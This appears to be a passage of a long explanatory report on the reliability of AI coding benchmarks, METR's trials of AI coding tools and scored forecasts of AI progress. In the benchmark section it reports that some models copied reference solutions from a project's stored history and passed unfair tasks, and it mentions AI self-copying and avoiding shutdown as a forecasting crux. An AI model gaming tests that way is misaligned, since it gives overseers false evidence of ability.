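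SWE-Bench Pro had 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, and the average human solution changed 107 lines of code across four files. Scale AI reported that models scoring over 70% on SWE-bench Verified scored far lower on Pro. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, began tracking Pro on its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls the benchmark a "clearer signal" of advanced coding ability.

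OpenAI had looked for contamination in Pro and found much less. But its February post doesn't mention any audit of Pro's tests, even though OpenAI had just explained how badly such tests could fail.

The next day, an outsider published an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with help from Claude, and urged people not to switch. Many of the tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One test required a wrong answer because it came from a version of a program in which "is not one of" did the same thing as "is one of". Another outsider reviewed the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the benchmark's maintainers, who did not reply.

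In May, Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, reached a similar conclusion. It drew 30 random tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE and had an AI model judge the patches that ten model set-ups produced. VentureBeat reported that Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. Datacurve put the same rates for DeepSWE at 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, but its criticism of Pro roughly matched that of people with no commercial interest.

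In mid-June Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's stored history. The switch raised the score of OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, moving it ahead of Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8.

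OpenAI published its own audit on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. By then, the best score on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise probably came from changes in how people ran the models, since Deng and colleagues also give scores of up to 43.6% for models from 2025. The audit followed both the rise and the complaints, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* names no single trigger. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, because GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on the version of Pro that Artificial Analysis used, against 64 to 84 on other tests.

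An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation. The estimate may be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

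Some of the broken tasks were too easy to pass, so they do not lower the highest score a model could fairly earn. The figures are shares of the 731 tasks.

| | Engineers | AI agents and researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 34.1% | 27.4% |
| Broken mainly because the tests check too little | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| Broken for other reasons | 24.7% | 23.3% |
| Fair ceiling | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Best score | 80.3% | 80.3% |

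By either count, the best-scoring model passed more tasks than there were fair ones. Even if it solved every fair task, it must also have passed between 26 and 37 tasks with unfair tests or misleading instructions, whether by memory, copying or a lucky guess. People had looked for faults in Verified because scores on it had stalled, but scores on Pro kept climbing, which looked like progress.

In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) described a revised version that repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%) and kept 642. That share is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, probably because many tasks needed some repair but were not broken. The revisers also noticed that Pro's longer lists of requirements often copied the reference solution. Deng and colleagues had written those lists so that models would not fail because a detail was left unstated, but in some tasks they overcorrected and gave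 away the answer.

### How better models made auditing cheaper

In 2024 OpenAI needed three human ratings for each of 1,699 tasks, or about 5,100 in all. By July 2026 software could screen every task in SWE-bench Pro, leaving 286 for people to examine. OpenAI said flaws had recently become easier to detect because models could now inspect tests, patches and unusual cases in much more depth.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) extends this to SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training models. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol audited 2,265 tasks under a rule that no verdict could rest on judgement alone. To show that a test was too strict, a model had to write a different but reasonable fix and run the test to confirm that it rejected the fix. The models produced such evidence against 1,091 tasks, 48% of the total, and both companies' models agreed on 963 of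 them. Faulty tasks were much harder to repair than to detect, and only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the checks.

AI models used as auditors also need auditing, because a model may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason and still get credit for a correct detection. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a finding that counting these detections as correct can inflate the models' detection rate for known defects by up to 54 percentage points.

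The cheaper methods have not made audits more open. OpenAI released all its annotations in 2024, but *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that it never published which tasks it had judged broken in 2026. Other people therefore cannot check its verdicts or drop the bad tasks. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a community repair, had to start from 119 tasks that people had publicly complained about. It revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

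### Which coding tests people trust now

*TestJack* (October 2026) still calls SWE-bench Verified the de facto standard, eight months after OpenAI abandoned it. Epoch AI, which published the reassuring 2025 review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

No single test has taken over. Artificial Analysis has replaced or upgraded parts of its coding index five times since launching it in May 2026, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. It dropped DeepSWE in October, four months after adopting it. The November version averages three tests: FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes to real projects by whether a maintainer would accept them; Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has 66 tasks for agents that work by typing commands; and a set of 124 questions about how existing code works.

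The highest score in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure them. A high score on any of these tests doesn't show how much a model speeds up working programmers, which takes a controlled trial to measure.

Researchers have already found faults in some of the newer tests. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 36 of the 106 DeepSWE tasks it checked gave full marks to the reference solution even with one piece missing. Datacurve's much lower figure of 0.3% came from patches written by models, so both results may be right, but the tests were clearly easier to pass with faulty code than Datacurve's figure suggested. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, 6 of 66 tasks accepted output that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Version 4.1 has updated grading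 programs.

Cognition keeps the FrontierCode tasks private, which protects them from contamination but prevents most outsiders from checking them. Outsiders could expose Pro's faults within a day of OpenAI's recommendation because 731 of its tasks were public. Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes a score should also publish the audit results, the checks for leaked answers, and a separate score on the cleaner part of the test. He wants the same for the private tests that companies now quote when they launch a model. Artificial Analysis provides a partial check on FrontierCode because it has the tasks and runs them itself. It gives an attempt zero if the agent looked up the real solution.

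## The trial of AI coding tools that contradicted its participants

In early 2025, most people, including programmers, thought it was obvious that AI coding tools saved programmers time. A randomized controlled trial found that the tools instead slowed down one group of expert programmers. When the same researchers tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which partly undermined the method.

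### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the trial on AI tools available from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants wrote open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

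Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers put the finished code through their project's normal review and reported the hours they had spent.

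METR fixed the tasks before the coin toss so that a developer could not look more productive by splitting one job into three. Earlier field trials had counted lines of code or accepted changes, and AI can raise both without developers getting more done, for instance by writing longer code. Laboratory trials had mostly used artificial exercises. In one trial, developers with AI built a simple web server 56% faster.

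In the raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. But chance had given that group slightly harder tasks, judging by the developers' own forecasts, so Becker and colleagues adjusted for difficulty with a regression. In essence it was

log(time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI).

The adjusted slowdown was 19% (b = 0.174, and e^0.174 ≈ 1.19), with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The data are therefore consistent with a slowdown as small as 2%, but not with the speed-up that people expected.

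| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecasts | −24% |
| Developers' estimates afterwards | −20% |
| 34 experts in economics | −39% |
| 54 experts in machine learning | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The outside experts had read a detailed description of the study, and METR offered each of them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. Economists and machine learning researchers gave nearly the same figure, and both groups were wrong by almost 60 percentage points. They had probably relied on the same benchmark scores and earlier studies, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Fortune reported that the result also surprised Becker and Rush. Their co-author David Rein had doubted that the trial was worth running, because he thought a speed-up was obvious.

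### Why experience did not reveal the slowdown

A developer can't do the same task fresh twice, once with AI and once without. Someone who finishes a task with AI in two hours can only compare that with an estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. These developers were fairly good at estimating, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But the forecasts still accounted for only 35 to 41% of the variation in those times. With so much variation unexplained, a delay of twenty minutes is easy to miss.

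Careful records would not have helped an individual developer much either. Each developer did about 15 tasks, and the width of the published interval implies that task times typically varied by a factor of nearly two, even after adjusting for difficulty. By this rough estimate, if AI slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about three in ten would still have records showing that it sped them up, just by chance. METR needed to pool all 246 tasks to detect the slowdown.

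AI also changed what the work felt like. METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. In the usable ones, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for taking less time.

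This may explain how an optional tool could slow developers down. They could have stopped using AI if they had noticed the delay, but they thought it was helping, so they kept using it. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism as one of the likely causes of the slowdown.

### What the trial could and could not explain

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They judged five likely, nine unclear and six unlikely, and warned that this evidence was speculative because it came mostly from interviews and small subgroups.

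Besides over-optimism, the likely causes of the slowdown were specific to the setting. The developers knew their code so well that AI could add little, and they seemed to lose more time on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complicated, and working on them required unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line must stay because an old version of the program depends on it. The AI was also unreliable: developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

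Cheating was an unlikely cause, since METR found only three cases in 54 recordings, and so were outdated models. Other ways of measuring time or calculating the effect gave similar results. But the developers knew they were in an experiment, and some said this had led them to overuse AI. They also chose the order of their tasks after the coin toss. They may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time with it, though a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

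Critics mostly questioned the developers' skill with Cursor, which only 44% had used before. The technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear argued that METR had measured people learning a new tool, and pointed out that the one developer with more than 50 hours of practice in Cursor was 20% faster with AI. One developer's result is weak evidence. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours. The experts had also been told to expect even less experience with Cursor, and they still forecast a large speed-up. The developers' inexperience therefore doesn't explain the forecasting errors, although much more practice might have changed the result.

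Becker and colleagues included a table of claims that they said their evidence did not support. Two of these were that AI slows down most developers and that future models would not speed up the trial's participants on the same projects.

### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were starting to use agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. In February 2026 it published results based on data from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

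| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect. METR did not trust either number and thought the true speed-up was probably larger. Several things had gone wrong, mostly because developers had come to depend on AI. Random assignment makes the tasks inside a trial comparable with each other, but not with the tasks that people keep out.

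1. Some developers stayed away. More of them than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off as well.
2. Those who joined held tasks back. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.
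3. Some who lost the coin toss never finished the task. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. If people mostly abandon the longest jobs, the ones left make working by hand look quicker than it is.
4. Developers ran agents in the background. Someone might start an agent, work on something else for an hour, and then record that hour for both tasks. The records would then show two hours for one hour of work.

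To see how much the second problem could matter, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI saves 5 minutes on each of six tasks and 60 minutes on each of the other four, so it saves 270 of the 1,000 minutes, or 27%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial will measure a saving of 5%, however many times those tasks are randomly assigned.

Losing developers who refuse to work without AI biases the estimate only if their optimism tracks real gains, and the first trial had just shown that such optimism can be wrong. An outsider writing as TFD tested this on METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026). TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD had tried several cut-offs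 and chosen one that gave a large difference, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, developers' expectations seem to have partly tracked real gains, which supports METR's view of the direction of the bias.

TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. That gave a speed-up of about 20%. Nobody can properly correct for tasks that were never recorded, and TFD did not present the figure as a best guess. It chose assumptions that would push the estimate up.

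METR's wording varied a little. In February it called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speed-up. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, says the data suggest that recent models "cause material acceleration". The February wording fits the intervals better, though interviews with the developers also suggested a speed-up.

### How a correct figure became misleading

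The first trial corrected a shared sincere error within weeks of the end of the period it covered, far faster than the errors about machine translation or neural networks were corrected. But the correction was about particular tools, which were soon obsolete.

On 24 July 2026, five months after the follow-up, the Chinese portal Sina carried the slowdown as news. Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), whose title means that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%, does not mention the follow-up. (The title also gets the arithmetic slightly wrong, since taking 19% more time per task means doing about 16% less work per hour.)

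Researchers kept using the figure too. In May, *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cited it among the main findings on AI coding assistants. In June, *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) used it as part of the "empirical basis" for arguing that programmers need oversight and judgement more than automation. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) combined it with other studies to conclude that expertise and mature code can reverse the effect of AI, and drew lessons for teaching. All three report the 2025 result correctly, but applying it to 2026 is risky because developers were by then using much better models in a different way. Becker and colleagues had warned against this in print, but many readers overlooked the warning, as readers of *Perceptrons* had overlooked the word "intuitive".

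The correction also reached fewer people than the original. Birchtree (2026) remembered the slowdown result being "all over the place" but came across the February update only later, by chance. Others heard of the update and overcorrected. In April, Bowley (2026) complained in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were sharing the second trial as proof of an 18% boost. They had taken the estimate for ten returning developers, left out its confidence interval and ignored METR's statement that the data were unreliable.

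### What people say about their own speed

METR still needed a way to track the effect of AI on productivity, and surveys are inexpensive. In May, it published a survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The second trial's estimates of 4% and 18% less time mean working about 1.04 and 1.22 times as fast. The survey covered newer tools and other kinds of work, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the gap between them is very wide.

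The survey also asked how much more valuable people's work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR separates gains on the tasks people would have done anyway, gains on the tasks they now do, and gains in value. These can differ a lot. Suppose a researcher spends four hours on an experiment, where AI is no help, and four more using AI to build charts that would have taken 40 hours by hand. That day's work would have taken 44 hours without AI, so the researcher can honestly report being 5.5 times as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the charts and spent all eight hours on the experiment. If the charts are of little use, the day was worth less than it would have been without AI.

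METR found other reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work to inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned to discount their impressions, possibly too much.

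AI companies have used similar surveys of their own staff, some with fewer than 20 people, as evidence of how far AI is speeding up their research. A shared illusion of speed would mislead them about that too. (METR has since studied the question with internal evidence from one company, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

### Trials in which everyone uses AI

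If developers won't work without AI, researchers can compare one AI with another. METR piloted this in late 2026 and reported the results in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

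This design avoids two problems of the second trial, because participants don't have to give up AI and don't choose which tasks to submit. But it loses what made the 2025 trial unusual, which was that developers worked on their own backlogs. Here the work is one set exercise with a clear score. The design also compares two models with each other, so it can't show how using either compares with working unaided.

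Studies of ordinary work find smaller gains. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers through the first four months of 2026 and estimated that those who took up coding agents merged about 24% more changes into their projects than they otherwise would have. Adoption was not random, so the estimate depends on how well the statistics allowed for differences between adopters and non-adopters. The engineers already had other AI tools, so 24% is the gain from adding agents to those.

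Some of the time AI saves may be lost later in the process. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised output. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, because people still had to check the code.

That could also explain the result of an accidental experiment in June 2026, when a US export-control order cut developers off from Fable 5 for two and a half weeks and most of them went back to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the amount of work they merged barely changed. Opus 4.8 is closer to Fable 5 than the model in METR's pilot was, which would shrink the difference. A better model could also save hours on a set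 task while barely changing how much work gets merged, if the code still waits just as long for a reviewer.

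## Forecasts of AI progress and their scores

Economists and machine learning researchers had given METR numerical predictions about AI coding tools beforehand, so METR could show that both groups had misjudged the tools. Scored forecasts apply the same method to future events, using probabilities with dates attached. Since 2022 several groups have forecast AI progress this way, and most expected slower progress than occurred. Their scores showed the error, but most of the forecasters have changed their minds only a little.

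A common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest when q equals p. Forecasters therefore do best by reporting what they really believe.

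### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They included experts in those subjects and superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in the past, mostly on geopolitical questions.

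By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four results in AI.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
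| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups thought all four results unlikely. On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score would be (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. A single miss like this proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, but four misses in the same direction are harder to explain by chance.

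The same people expected too much of climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The participants were therefore not simply cautious about new technology. Superforecasters came closer than experts on these questions, which partly explains why the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

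Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suit such methods. Extending a trend would not necessarily have predicted the Olympiad result, but forecasters whose detailed reasoning leads far from the trend should probably want a good explanation for the difference.

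### How much four surprises prove

The experts gave every AI result a higher probability than the superforecasters did, and Bayes' rule shows how much this should raise our confidence in the experts' view of AI. For each result,

new odds = old odds × (experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' probability).

The four ratios in the table multiply to about 65. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally plausible would end up favouring the experts' view 65 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%.

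This is valid only if the four results were independent, and they plainly weren't, because better language models raise scores on many tests at once. If the superforecasters had thought the results were independent, they would have given all four together a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and few of them would probably have accepted a bet at those odds.

At the other extreme, suppose AI could reach gold-medal standard only if it had also reached the other three scores. The probability of all four results is then the probability of the medal, which was 8.6% for experts and 2.3% for superforecasters. The ratio is 3.7, which raises the probability that the experts had the better view from 50% to only 79%. The correct ratio depends on how closely each group thought the results were linked, but it is probably much nearer to 3.7 than to 65. Picking out the results that surprised everyone also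 favours whichever group expected more progress.

### Short-run scores and the risk of extinction

The tournament focused mainly on long-run forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers hoped to learn whether people with accurate short-run forecasts tended to agree with one group.

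The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So far, an outsider who trusted only the most accurate quarter of participants would not know whether to worry about these risks.

This limits how far scoring forecasts can correct errors about risk. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the 1% forecast over the 6% forecast by a ratio of only 0.99/0.94, or about 1.05. Forecasters can build a record on frequent events, such as new benchmark scores, but it is not clear that this skill carries over to forecasting extinction. Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and a relationship may appear then.

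### Argument without agreement

Participants in the tournament also had four months to persuade one another and could earn money by doing so, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants were more likely to have looked for evidence that confirmed their views than to have weighed the evidence impartially, especially on questions about the distant future, where a wrong forecast could not soon embarrass them. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

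Some participants had more mundane explanations. One recalled that replies took more than a week, by which time the details were forgotten, and that the dozen usernames they worked with were mostly anonymous. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 experts worried about AI. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median worried participant put in 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

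| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 167 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute even this small change to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

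The two groups then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

Near-term questions had so little power because the groups largely agreed about capability. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A sceptic could be wrong about every benchmark this decade and still believe, without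 contradiction, that extinction by 2100 was very unlikely.

The institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, which made convergence less likely. Researchers in other fields don't usually change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

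### The expert panel and its overtaken forecasts

A single survey shows what forecasters believed at the time, but not how they respond to being wrong. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public.

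The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the report appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%.

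The result was less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out in a comment, the set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The experts had still greatly underestimated the pace of progress, because a score they expected in five years arrived within weeks.

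The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that it included a question on METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The longest time horizon of any model was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

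The panel's broader beliefs changed more slowly. In both the first and eighth surveys, participants estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| Group | First survey, 2025 | Eighth survey, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
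| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Of the participants who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which roughly halved the gap between the groups.

We can't fairly call this stubbornness without knowing what surprised each person. Someone who underestimated AI's score on a coding benchmark could reasonably think the result has little to do with how AI will affect society by 2040. A fifth of a point is also a noticeable change in a group's average over nine months. But the near-term misses were mostly in one direction and many individuals moved in the other, so the panel did not treat the scores as settling much.

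The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) were also decades away. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The definition was strict, requiring a commercial system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

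### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. The panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially assist in solving it. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, though a quarter of experts gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. The median chance by 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

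OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A few months earlier, the median forecast from 17 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. That question sets a stricter standard than a proof alone, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the result.

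None of this has formally settled the panel's question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Clay's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

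The 2027 question will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", although AI had found the proofs by 2026. A forecaster who gave it 0% because they thought AI was hopeless at mathematics would then get a perfect score, while one who foresaw the proofs but overlooked the two-year rule would get a bad one. Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no". The one earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication to recognition, and the same delay now would push recognition to at least 2033.

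The experts' 20% for 2030 may therefore partly reflect the rules. Mayland thought so too, but also suspected that some forecasters had missed a relevant statement. In early 2025, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and gave it more weight than most of the panel seems to have.

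### A vote share reported as a probability

The panel's first report contained an error that its 23 authors had missed. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked each participant what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 if offered descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress.

Yarrow Bouchard, an outside reader, noticed the difference within days of publication. Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compares it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

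Bouchard could not convince the institute of this at first, but another reader, who writes as titotal, did. The arithmetic, adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), shows how much the wording matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 85% of the panel to vote for "rapid", and if it doesn't, 20% will vote for it anyway. Under the panel's scoring rule, which penalises squared errors, the best answer is the average vote share:

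0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

Under the same assumptions about how the panel votes, an expert who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 5% chance.

By 2 December, about three weeks after publishing the report, the institute had changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". Copies with the old wording remain online. The corrected sentence is accurate but much less informative, because nobody knows which question people thought they were answering. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

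The institute asked about a vote because votes can be counted, while a direct forecast of "rapid progress" could not be scored if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. titotal suggested asking for both the direct probability and the vote. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, argued that the mistake had no large effect on its five main findings, each of which rested on several kinds of evidence. That seems right, but the 23% was one of the easiest figures to quote.

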